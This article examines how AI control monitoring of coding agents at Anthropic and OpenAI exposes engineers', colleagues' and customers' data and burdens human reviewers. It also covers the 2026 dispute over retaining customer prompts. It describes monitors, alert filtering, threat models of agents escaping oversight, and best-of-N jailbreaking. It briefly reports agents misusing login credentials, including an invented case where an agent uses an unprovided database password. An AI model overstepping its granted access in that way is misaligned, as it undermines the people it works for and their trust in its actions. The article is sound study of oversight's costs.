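# Privacy, workplace surveillance and labour harms caused by AI control measures

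## What AI control records, and whose data it touches

AI control is a set of safety measures meant to work even if the AI system is trying to cause harm. Companies first try to train their AI systems to pursue the aims that makers and users intend, which is called alignment. Control is the fallback in case that training has failed. The company treats the system as possibly untrustworthy, logs what it does, has software check the logs, limits what it can reach, and has people review a small number of doubtful cases. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, gave an early statement of the idea in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, arguing that laboratories should be able to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if their AI systems deliberately work against the safeguards.

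Control mostly concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by opening files, running commands and sending messages. Because agents work among people, a log of what an agent did also contains what an employee and her colleagues wrote and the company's information about its customers. Someone then has to read the doubtful cases as part of their job. Whether this harms anyone, and how badly, is a separate question from whether control works.

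Engineers who design such safeguards start from a threat model, a statement of who or what might cause harm, how, and which outcomes count as harm. Google DeepMind published one in June 2026 for the agents Google uses internally. In it, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), DeepMind assumes that a powerful agent might try to escape oversight, copy a model out of the company or start an unauthorised deployment. None of these harms is caused by the monitoring itself.

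With AI control, companies are applying methods they developed for watching employees to software that employees direct. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), which introduced the DeepMind plan, compared an untrusted agent to a rogue employee who already has access to the office. Rohin Shah also told Fortune that the team borrows a lot from security work on malicious staff (*Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, 2026).

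### From log to reviewer

The log of one AI session is a transcript containing the person's instructions, the files and messages the AI read, its reasoning and its actions. The consent form for *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that replays programmers' recorded chats with coding agents, tells volunteers that they are handing over their own messages, the agent's messages, every command the agent ran and its output, and the contents of every file the agent read or wrote. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also lists metadata, such as timestamps, user and session identifiers and location.

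An automated monitor, usually an AI model itself, then goes through the transcripts and marks the suspicious ones. Nobody proposes that people read them all. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, projected in *AI Control* (2025) that laboratories would soon run agents for days at a time and in numbers too large for meaningful human oversight. BlueDot Impact writes in *AI control* that a full human check of an agent's code would take too long, so software picks out the most suspicious parts.

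Anything the monitor marks is an alert. In human review, a reviewer then reads all or part of the transcript and decides whether the alert is real. The reviewer, often called an "auditor" in the control literature, may be a member of staff, a contractor or an employee of the customer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* also lists human approval of consequential actions as a control measure, which involves a person before the agent acts.

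These measures are already at least partly in use. Shah and Flynn described an internal prototype at Google that had analysed a million coding tasks and passed its findings to people. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, by August 2026, after-the-fact monitoring covered most internal use of its frontier agents.

### A billing fault

In an invented case, an engineer at a subscription company asks a coding agent to find out why some customers are paying twice in the same month. She pastes in the support ticket and adds that she has lost two days to the problem and needs it fixed before her performance review on Friday. The agent reads the discussion under the ticket, where a colleague says he wrote the billing code but can't help this week because he is in hospital for tests. To reproduce the fault, the agent looks up one of the double payments in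 the live database. The record contains the customer's name, address and payment history, along with a support desk note that the customer lost their job in March and has asked for more time to pay.

The agent ran that query with a database password it found in a configuration file. The engineer hadn't mentioned a password. A monitor flags the step, and a reviewer on the security team opens the transcript. He reads it from the top, because whether the agent overstepped depends on what the engineer asked for. He finds that her team keeps the password in that file for this purpose, and he closes the alert as a false positive. During the six-minute review, he also learns about the hospital tests, the lost job and the performance review.

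Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected 635,886 agent sessions from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Sessions with a usable log averaged about 46 tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command. File operations made up 40 per cent of these calls and command-line work another 37 per cent, so much of what a log contains is material the agent fetched for itself. More than four in ten sessions started from a comment or review on a proposed code change, and only about one in five from a prompt that a developer typed directly to the agent. Logs often also include the surrounding discussion among colleagues.

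Customers' records are harder to judge from this collection because public projects have little reason to contain any, whereas a company's private billing system holds many.

The engineer could not have prevented much of this by being careful. One developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of how AI coding assistants change attitudes to security, advised colleagues not to share client details, security keys or specifics of the system's architecture with AI. That advice is sound when a person pastes text into a chat window, but it helps less when an agent opens the customer's record on its own, forty steps after the engineer's last message.

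Researchers who handle such logs treat them as sensitive. Before releasing its collection of coding sessions from developers who had opted in, *SWE-chat* (2026) used one program to strip names, email addresses and phone numbers from every message, and another to remove passwords and access keys. Other groups withheld more, according to Richards and colleagues. One released more than 4,000 conversations without any prompts, tool inputs or agent output, and a team at Microsoft published only aggregate figures on 13.5 million.

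A company practising control can't go that far, because a reviewer needs the parts those teams deleted. The reviewer could usually investigate with customers' names masked, but not with the commands removed. This is also why advice on how much to log differs. Ezell and colleagues recommended that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for a limited period, and redact them when reporting an incident. The security paper *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) calls for selective logging with controlled access, because logs may hold sensitive user data. It notes that most agents currently write to a simple file with weaker protection than an operating system gives its own logs. Control favours complete logs, since nobody knows in advance which step will matter.

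### Who stands to lose what

Of the four people in the example, the engineer is exposed in the most detail. The transcript shows what she asked for, where she got stuck, how she talks under pressure and how long the job took her. She could lose standing with her employer, and conceivably her job if a reviewer mistakes the agent's act for her own.

Her colleague wrote to his team, and he may not know that an agent read the thread or that a transcript of it exists. He loses control over who at his own company knows about his health, which could affect his prospects there.

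The customer is worse off in one respect, because they are outside the company, have no manager to ask and are not told that anything has happened. They immediately lose confidentiality, and each further copy of the record also increases the risk of theft. There may be several copies, because if the engineer's company buys its agent from an AI provider, the provider may keep a transcript too.

Reviewers are harmed by the work itself rather than by exposure of their own secrets. They spend hours closely examining material that is nearly always innocent, and they are blamed if they approve the one case that isn't. The UK AI Security Institute has suggested that tests of control may need to estimate how accurately people judge such cases under time constraints, so it appears to expect reviewers to work under time pressure.

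These losses fall under three harms.

People lose privacy when information leaves the setting in which they gave it and reaches people or uses they had no reason to expect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, calls this a violation of "contextual integrity". It can happen even if the information was never secret and never leaked. The colleague had told his whole team about the hospital, but he still lost some privacy when the security department read about it. The definition is less clear about information that only a machine reads. If a monitor reads the thread and raises no alert, and the company deletes the transcript that night, the colleague has probably lost very little. If the company keeps the transcript, it could still reach other people or be put to other uses. Mondaq's *AI Meeting Assistants*, written for companies that let software transcribe their meetings, warns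 that conversations that once went unrecorded become permanent, searchable records, available to litigants and, under some contracts, to the vendor for "product improvement".

Workplace surveillance means the recording or scoring of people's work by someone with power over their jobs. It can do harm even when the records contain only facts about work and nothing private. In October 2026 *The Guardian* reported that Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, was using AI to record every customer call its staff made and score it on more than 50 points. Managers received a pass or fail result and used the data to evaluate performance, according to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026). One worker contrasted this with the old practice of listening to calls occasionally to check compliance. The Co-op said that it did not recognise the criticism, and that the tool supports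 staff and makes no decisions. A control log has a different purpose, but the engineer's transcript contains everything needed to score programmers in a similar way.

Burden on reviewers is the toll of the reading itself: monotony, time pressure, responsibility for mistakes and, in some jobs, disturbing content.

### Control, misuse monitoring and quality review

Companies were reading AI transcripts for misuse monitoring and quality review before anyone practised AI control. In misuse monitoring they look for people using an AI system to cause harm, and in quality review they look for poor answers so that they can improve the product. Much of the evidence on the three harms comes from these two practices and from older forms of workplace monitoring.

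| Practice | What the company is looking for | What people end up reading |
|---|---|---|
| Control monitoring | Harmful behaviour by the AI itself | Sessions in which an agent did something suspicious, mostly in the course of work |
| Misuse monitoring | People using the AI to do harm | Conversations that look abusive, criminal or dangerous |
| Quality review | Answers the company could improve | Samples of ordinary use |

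*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which more than 100 contributors helped to write, covers the control of AI systems in one chapter and the monitoring of users in another, on societal resilience. It calls for methods of spotting risky users with few false positives and names privacy as a key challenge in tracking how people use AI.

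The tools used to monitor AI agents overlap with those used to monitor staff and business performance. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, part of a security guide, presents agent monitoring as one process that can both detect misuse and link an agent's output to cost savings, resolution time and customer satisfaction. It also points to commercial products, including a Microsoft tool for managing insider risk, the danger posed by a company's own staff. Once a company has the transcripts, it can use them for new purposes without collecting more data.

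A review of an AI's actions can also become a review of a person. When the reviewer opened the billing alert, he had to find out whether the agent had tried to use the password on its own or because the engineer told it to. If she had, the AI was following instructions, and the review would turn to her conduct. Although the controls are aimed at the software, a reviewer cannot decide whether it was at fault without examining the person who instructed it.

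Some findings from the neighbouring practices should therefore carry over well. If quality reviewers can recognise people from transcripts after a filter has removed their names, control reviewers reading similar text can too. Research on how people cope with watching for rare events over long periods also applies, since the reviewer's task is similar whatever the alert is about. Studies of monitored employees are a less certain guide, because their results probably depend on whether staff believe the record can be used against them. A company could keep control logs away from line managers, but staff might not believe that it does.

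The evidence on disturbing content applies least to AI control. Misuse monitoring picks out the worst things people type, whereas an alert from a coding agent typically shows commands and configuration files. Shah and Flynn reported that most of the events flagged at Google came from agents that had misread an instruction or pursued a user's goal too eagerly. Reviewing such events all day is more likely to be tedious than traumatic, though reviewers would see other material from agents that handle email or customer complaints.

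The option to refuse does not carry over from quality review to AI control either. A company can run quality review on a sample and leave out anyone who objects, with little effect on the result. But one of the three measures of success in Google's plan is the share of agent traffic that is monitored, so every engineer who opts out makes control worse by that measure.

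## Monitoring of employees' AI sessions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has still let some of its employees opt out of monitoring. It mentions them in a footnote to its *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, in which it argues that its model Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions. In an appendix, Anthropic explains how it monitors its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published figures on its own system a month later. Both companies were writing for readers who worry about dangerous AI, so most of the effects on staff have to be inferred from the figures.

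### Anthropic's monitor

The system described in the appendix covers Claude Code, a coding agent and the tool Anthropic's staff use most to let a model act directly on files and systems. For more than 90 per cent of employees, a separate AI model checks a sample of the agent's edits and commands. Sampling protects an engineer's privacy less than it might seem to, because whenever the monitor checks one command, it also analyses all the other actions in the session, which can include an afternoon's work.

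In February 2026 this monitor raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model discarded the common kinds of false positive, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. An AI control researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or about one transcript for every 500 alerts. Anthropic doesn't give the number of summaries, which matters for privacy because the researcher can also learn from them what employees were working on. It also doesn't say whether one session can produce several alerts, so outsiders can't work out how many employees the 10,000 alerts involved.

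Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released in April with a stronger model, put the figure at about 50 transcripts a week. The company's Risk Report of August 2026, which covers events up to mid-July, gives the same number. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, repeats the figure. This level probably depends on researchers' time rather than the number of alerts. Fifty transcripts a week is about 2,600 a year, which would average one session per person at a company where 2,600 people use agents.

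The average doesn't show whose sessions get picked. According to the passage thezvi quotes, the monitors look for deception of the user, serious departures from what the user wanted, sabotage, weakened security and attempts to escape observation. These are all faults in the AI, but an engineer whose job is to change permissions or test security controls will produce sessions that look like them every week, unlike a colleague who mostly edits web pages.

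Anthropic also logs most of the AI use that it excludes from this monitoring. Perhaps no person or monitor will ever read those logs, but the company could later find another use for them.

### The privacy opt-out

The footnote refers to "a fairly small minority of employees". As an example of why, Anthropic says that some people use Claude Code with user data that needs privacy protections its monitor is "not yet able to provide".

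In Anthropic's example, the exemption protects the users whose data an employee handles, not the employee's own privacy, although the words "for example" allow for other reasons. The exemption also wouldn't help the colleague in the billing case, whose hospital tests came up in a discussion thread. He isn't a user of the product, and he had no say in whether the engineer's sessions would be monitored.

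An opt-out also works best for people who know in advance that they will handle sensitive data, such as someone who analyses customer conversations all day. The engineer with the billing fault probably wouldn't have thought to ask for one, because the agent, not the engineer, opened the customer's record. To protect that customer, the monitor would have to recognise personal data when it appears and mask it before a reviewer opens the transcript. Anthropic may be working towards this, given the word "yet".

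It is unclear what happened to the opt-out afterwards. In April Anthropic wrote that its monitors covered "most internal users", without mentioning an opt-out, and the August passage repeats the phrase. ai.rud.is reports that the monitoring still did not cover every employee at that point. Some of the employees not covered may have opted out in February, or their tools may not have been connected. At the end of August, Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls could leave less room for individual exemptions unless the company deliberately allows them.

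### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI described its monitoring system in a March 2026 post, *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. The system monitors 99.9 per cent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. The monitor, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives everything the agent saw and did in each session, along with its reasoning. The reasoning can add to what the log contains about the user, because the agent may write down guesses about her intentions while working out what she wants.

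IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had by then run the system for five months and monitored tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an AI scheming consistently against the company. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels.

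A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most about one session in 20,000 triggered an alert. Many of these alerts came from staff who were provoking the agents to test them. Those employees presumably expected somebody to look, so fewer than 1,000 people had their ordinary work unexpectedly reviewed.

OpenAI sends the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. If it meets that deadline at night and at weekends, someone has to be on call. The deadline also leaves little time to remove names or customer details by hand, so any masking would have to be automatic.

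### What the companies tell their staff

Anthropic's employees probably know that the monitor exists, since being able to opt out implies that they have heard of it. The company also lets its technical employees read the text it removed from the public version of its February report, and it shares the unredacted version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a plan for future safeguards, with all full-time employees. These documents explain the system in general, but in its February and April accounts of the monitor, the company doesn't say whether engineers find out that someone has read their sessions, or how long it keeps the logs. Contractors, and colleagues whose messages an agent happens to read, may know much less than full-time technical staff.

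It is also unclear who sees the sessions. The first human reader at Anthropic is an AI control researcher, who presumably has no say over the engineer's pay or promotion. But Anthropic says that when a reviewer finds strange behaviour, staff report it on the company's internal Slack, a workplace chat service, where many more colleagues can see the report than saw the transcript. Anthropic doesn't say whether these reports name the engineer or which channel they go to.

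IT Brief UK reported that members of OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team review the moderate alerts. An engineer might reasonably worry more about the second team, since security investigators are more likely to shift from examining the agent's conduct to examining hers. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether it tells engineers about a review or what limits it puts on access to the logs.

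Neither set of figures comes with a rule on disciplining employees. Anthropic could point out that its control monitor isn't aimed at people, since the February report excludes threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central part. Its security team runs a separate system for those threats, using tools from outside vendors to monitor servers and employees' devices for attackers and malicious insiders. As long as the two systems stay separate, engineers have some reason to think that control transcripts won't be used to discipline them.

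Anthropic plans to bring its monitoring of AI systems and of employees closer together. In the August report, as quoted by thezvi, the company describes a goal it calls "eyes on everything". It would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". The goal is for a time when AI can automate much more of the company's research, and its purpose is security, not measuring productivity. Still, it is the clearest evidence from either company that records of AI agents' activity may be used to investigate employees. Under such a system, it would be hard to keep a promise to use control logs only for monitoring AI.

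These disclosures are fairly good evidence that the monitoring exists and of its approximate size, because a company has little to gain by exaggerating how much it watches its staff. They are much weaker evidence about harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February deals with a small number of catastrophic risks, and the company says that its other policies and research address other concerns. Such a document would not normally mention a researcher worn down by reading transcripts or an engineer whose manager heard about a flagged session, so the lack of any mention is very weak evidence that these harms are absent. Outside checks have had the same focus. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the case for Opus 4.6 with nonpublic evidence from Anthropic, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring to find weaknesses. This work examined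 whether the safeguards hold, and finding out how they affect employees would require asking the employees.

### Why almost every alert is false

The number of innocent people's sessions a monitor flags depends heavily on how rare harm is. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a week and the AI does something harmful in 10 of them. That total is realistic, since OpenAI's tens of millions of sessions in five months come to at least 900,000 a week. Suppose also that the monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

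These rates are also close to published ones. In a February test, Anthropic's monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial sessions containing subtle attacks. In April Anthropic reported that its two current monitors flagged 1 and 1.2 per cent of the internal traffic they checked, nearly all of which was presumably harmless.

The monitor therefore raises 9 true alerts. It also raises false ones on 1 per cent of the other 999,990 sessions, which is about 10,000. The share of alerts that are real is

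9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 1 in 1,100. This is the base-rate problem: when the thing a test looks for is very rare, even a small error rate on the harmless cases swamps the true finds. The monitor is still doing something useful. Before the alert, the chance that a given session was harmful was 1 in 100,000, and the alert has raised it about ninety-fold. But a manager who took an alert as a sign of wrongdoing would be mistaken more than 99.9 per cent of the time. And in the remaining cases the wrongdoer would be the AI, not the engineer.

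The result depends on the figure of 10 harmful sessions, which is invented and may be too high for the most serious kind of harm. In February, Anthropic said that neither its monitors nor its employees had found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. If there are no such sessions, every alert about them is false.

The figure is probably too low for lesser misbehaviour. Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 has, very rarely, used login credentials in ways the user did not intend, which is close to what the agent did in the billing case. If the company counts such things as harm and there are 1,000 of them in a million sessions, the monitor catches 900 and raises 9,990 false alerts, so about 1 alert in 12 is real. That is far more bearable for a reviewer than 1 in 1,100, but eleven of every twelve sessions he opened would still belong to people whose agents had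 done nothing wrong.

### What it costs to read them

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, 10,000 false alerts a week would take 833 hours to review, which is the work of about 21 full-time reviewers working 40 hours each without breaks. The five-minute figure is an assumption, and it is too low for a long session. At fifteen minutes per alert, the company would need about 62 reviewers.

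Each false alert that a person reads takes five minutes of their working time and exposes the session of an engineer who did nothing wrong, including any information in it about colleagues and customers. With 10,000 false alerts a week, the 21 reviewers would open more than half a million such sessions a year. Reducing false alerts would help both the reviewers and the people whose information they see.

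There can be a conflict with safety, however. Anthropic reported in April that it had replaced one of its monitors with a version that reasons before giving its verdict. Detection rose from 92 to 100 per cent on artificial sessions with dangerous behaviour. The share of internal traffic flagged also rose, from 0.3 to 1 per cent, although part of that increase may come from changes in how staff used the agents. Applied to the million sessions above, the better monitor would catch, on average, about one more of the 10 harmful ones. It would also raise about 7,000 more false alerts, and reading them all would take another 583 hours a week. That may be justified if it prevents a catastrophe, but it would mean more work for reviewers and more of engineers' sessions being read.

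Growth in the use of agents increases false alerts and the time needed to read them. If the company's sessions rose 4.6-fold and the error rate stayed at 1 per cent, there would be 46,000 false alerts a week, which would take 3,833 hours to read.

| False positive rate | False alerts a week | Alerts that are real | Hours to read the false alerts | Full-time reviewers | Reviewers after 4.6-fold growth |
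|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,112 | 833 | 21 | 96 |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 1 in 334 | 250 | 6 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 112 | 83 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 | 8 | less than 1 | 1 |

The table assumes that the monitor catches nine of the ten harmful sessions at every error rate. In practice, a company that makes its monitor less sensitive will usually catch fewer.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported anything like 21 people reading alerts full time. Both reduce the reading by having software sort the alerts first. In April, a filter applied to one of Anthropic's monitors removed 95 per cent of its flags. In the example, that would leave 500 false alerts, which would take 42 hours to read, about one person's job. Even if the filter kept all 9 real alerts, which is optimistic, only 1 in 57 of the remaining alerts would be real.

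Filtering is probably the best thing the companies have done for their employees' privacy, even if they did it to save time. It cuts the number of innocent sessions that human reviewers open by a factor of twenty, but it also means that at least one more AI model processes every flagged session. The resulting loss of privacy depends on how long the company keeps the transcripts, and outsiders cannot judge it without a published retention period for these logs.

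A company could also keep its 21 reviewers as use grows and ask them to work faster. At 46,000 alerts a week, each reviewer would have about 65 seconds per alert. Anthropic acknowledges that staff who approve agents' commands one at a time already pay less attention because so few of the commands are malicious.

Anthropic's reviewers have fallen behind before, in work that doesn't involve employees' sessions. In spring 2026 its automated checks were flagging faults in training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and a person had to decide on each flag. Anthropic reported in August that new environments had been arriving faster than it could vet them, and that reviewers had dismissed some real faults as false positives. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which will probably make each one take longer to review.

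## The 2026 dispute over keeping customers' prompts for safety monitoring

Anthropic's employees have little say over how long the company keeps their sessions, but many of its business customers had negotiated contracts with zero data retention (ZDR), under which an AI provider keeps no prompts or outputs once it has processed a request. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew ZDR for its most capable models to monitor how customers used them. By September both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced ways of monitoring customers without holding readable copies of their data.

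The dispute was mostly about monitoring for misuse, but it bears on AI control because monitoring for misbehaving agents requires much the same stored transcripts. It is also a rare case in which those whose data filled the logs had enough bargaining power to change the rules. They were banks, law firms and software companies, however, and their interests aren't always the same as their employees'.

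### The 30-day rule

Under the terms in its customer help page *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic stored every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and every output, for 30 days from 9 June 2026. The two share one underlying model, but Anthropic added safeguards to Fable and sold it generally, while it reserved Mythos for approved partners. The change made no difference to people on consumer plans, whose chats Anthropic already stored, but it affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). They could keep ZDR for older models but could not opt out of storage for the new ones, whatever they had negotiated, as the analyst firm Forrester warned its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026).

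The rule took some months to develop. Anthropic records in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that its leadership received an internal report on 29 March about how new retention policies could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic's reason was that a monitor that checks one request at a time misses attacks spread over many. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. Each variation may look unremarkable on its own, so the monitor has to compare them to detect the attack, and it can't if the provider deletes each one after answering it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes another example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation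 and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

This is a good argument for keeping data for a while, but not for any particular length of time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" and never for 30 days in particular. The length matters to the people in the logs because, with steady use, a provider that kept data for seven days would hold less than a quarter as much of their material at any moment as one that kept it for 30.

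According to Forrester, Anthropic wanted the stored data partly to reduce false positives. A security tester's request for attack code looks alarming alone, but much less so when it follows an afternoon of messages about the tester's own server. With more data, reviewers may therefore open fewer harmless sessions, although each session they open will reveal more.

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, one of a small set of approved reviewers may open it through a controlled route, and each access is recorded in a tamper-proof log that reviewers can't suppress. *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) adds that the reviewers' tools prevent them from exporting or downloading the data. Anthropic automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged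 the content or the law requires the company to keep it.

The exception for flagged content lets Anthropic keep it for up to two years under the company's general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is about 24 times the normal period. If serious misuse is as rare among business customers as harmful behaviour is among agents, most of the conversations that Anthropic may keep for this long are harmless and come from people who did nothing wrong.

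Anthropic refers customers to a white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*, which covers the threat model and privacy controls for the retained data. Forrester says the paper describes the use cases, the protections and the circumstances in which data is kept beyond 30 days. A threat model for retained data differs from the ones behind AI control because the data itself needs protecting. The published controls suggest that Anthropic was concerned about misuse by people inside the company that holds the data. Approval and a controlled route guard against staff who browse out of curiosity, the block on downloads against staff who copy what they see, and the tamper-proof log against staff who hide that they looked. The controls do not protect against an employer or a court that obtains the data legitimately and uses it against someone.

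### The customers' objections

The difficulty for regulated companies was mostly that they had already made promises about their clients' data. A bank that lets a new supplier store its clients' information may have to notify those clients, rewrite contracts and satisfy its own rules on storage and audit. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* concedes all of this, and adds that many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. An approved reviewer at Anthropic is still an outsider under those rules.

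Lutkus, a lawyer writing on a security vendor's blog, argued that lawyers have to keep clients' confidences and understand the risks of the technology they use, so a lawyer who puts a privileged document into Fable 5 has to know that a copy will exist for a month. He also noticed that Anthropic said it had "instituted" logging of human access to retained data, and asked whether it had tracked such access before. The vendor has a commercial interest in customers being worried, but the question is fair.

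Some organisations acted on their objections. The Free Press Journal reported that Microsoft blocked its employees from selecting Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, while its lawyers studied the rule. TelecomLive's *Microsoft is not the only company ‘warning’ about using Anthropic Claude Fable* reported that Microsoft was rolling out the same model to its customers at the time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because this would have exposed its private questions.

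Two named organisations don't show how widespread the refusals were. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* refers to "many businesses" without giving a count. The effect is also hard to separate from a larger disruption, since a US export control order made Anthropic withdraw both models from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic's August risk report, quoted by Axios, is better evidence because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own business. Anthropic wrote that it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

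Refusing Fable 5 did not fully protect a company either. Forrester warned that any of the company's software suppliers could switch to the model overnight. A hospital that had refused the model might then still have its data pass through it, in a supplier's product and under the supplier's settings.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI told business customers that it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, the system that is supposed to make this safe.

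The customer's prompts and the model's responses go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to take action against the account. OpenAI's staff see no content except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for human review because US law requires it to report them.

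The system's weak point is correcting mistakes, because OpenAI's staff see a label and not the conversation, so they can't tell a false positive from a real attack. A customer who wants to contest a decision can choose to share the relevant content with OpenAI. Sharing is formally voluntary, but a company that has lost access to a tool it depends on will feel some pressure to hand over the session, along with whatever its employees and customers said in it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals among the challenges of such designs.

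OpenAI was by then testing the system with early customers, including Microsoft and the data company Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. It planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper at the same time. It is unclear how far the rollout had got by the end of November. That month, Metz reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI was alpha testing a further step, private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its models processed them.

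### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Reuters reported that Anthropic would let business customers keep the 30 days of data on their own cloud systems. Reuters's source said that the change had been in the works for months, with more than 100 customers involved. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the two companies had arrived at "the same solution", as The Stack reported. Competition with OpenAI may therefore have affected the timing of the announcement more than the design.

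Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. A customer who adopts all of it supplies a storage account with Amazon or Google and encrypts the data with its own keys. Anthropic's monitoring software scans that account from time to time for signs of a serious attack. If it finds any, it sends the customer's security team an alert called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the alert lists a category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which also receives an alert but can't open the data behind it.

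For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company itself runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The cloud company's staff can't read the content either.

| | The June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
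|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the transcripts | Anthropic, or the cloud company that supplies the model | The customer, or OpenAI in an option under development | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic by default | The customer | The customer |
| What the AI provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | The category and severity of an alert | An alert and metadata, without prompts or responses |
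| Who investigates alerts | Anthropic's reviewers | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer's security team, which reports back |

Under the new arrangement, Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as three separate options, and a company that chooses none of them remains under the June rule. Only eligible organisations can sign up, and people on consumer plans have no equivalent. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports from the company's documentation that, on Anthropic's own platform, the system covers requests made through the main programming interface but does not automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Claude Managed Agents. AI control is most concerned with agent sessions, which can hold more of other people's data than chats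 do.

While it built the system, Anthropic gave eligible customers ZDR on its Fable models as a stopgap, for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed this arrangement in November, when Fable 5.2 came out. In August the company had called retention "essential" for detecting attacks that span several requests, but by September it had waived it for some of its largest customers. It may have judged that a known bank using the model internally was unlikely to attack anyone. But Anthropic had also given stolen business credentials as a reason for monitoring traffic over time, and a bank's credentials can be stolen too. The stopgap suggests that Anthropic could tolerate less monitoring for a few months, at least with customers it trusted.

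### What the provider can still see

Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that the new system gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This goes too far, because under the older form of zero data retention the transcript was gone once the provider had answered, whereas now it exists for 30 days and software reads it repeatedly. The provider used to promise that nobody had the transcript, and now promises only that the provider itself doesn't have it.

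Customer-held keys don't prevent that reading, because the monitoring software has to decrypt text before it can scan it for patterns. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that, for ordinary chats and files, the customer creates the key, Anthropic uses it, and the customer's cloud provider logs each use. The key gives the customer a valuable record of access and a way to cut it off, but it doesn't make the text unreadable to the AI provider's software. Customers therefore have to trust that the software sends out only alerts.

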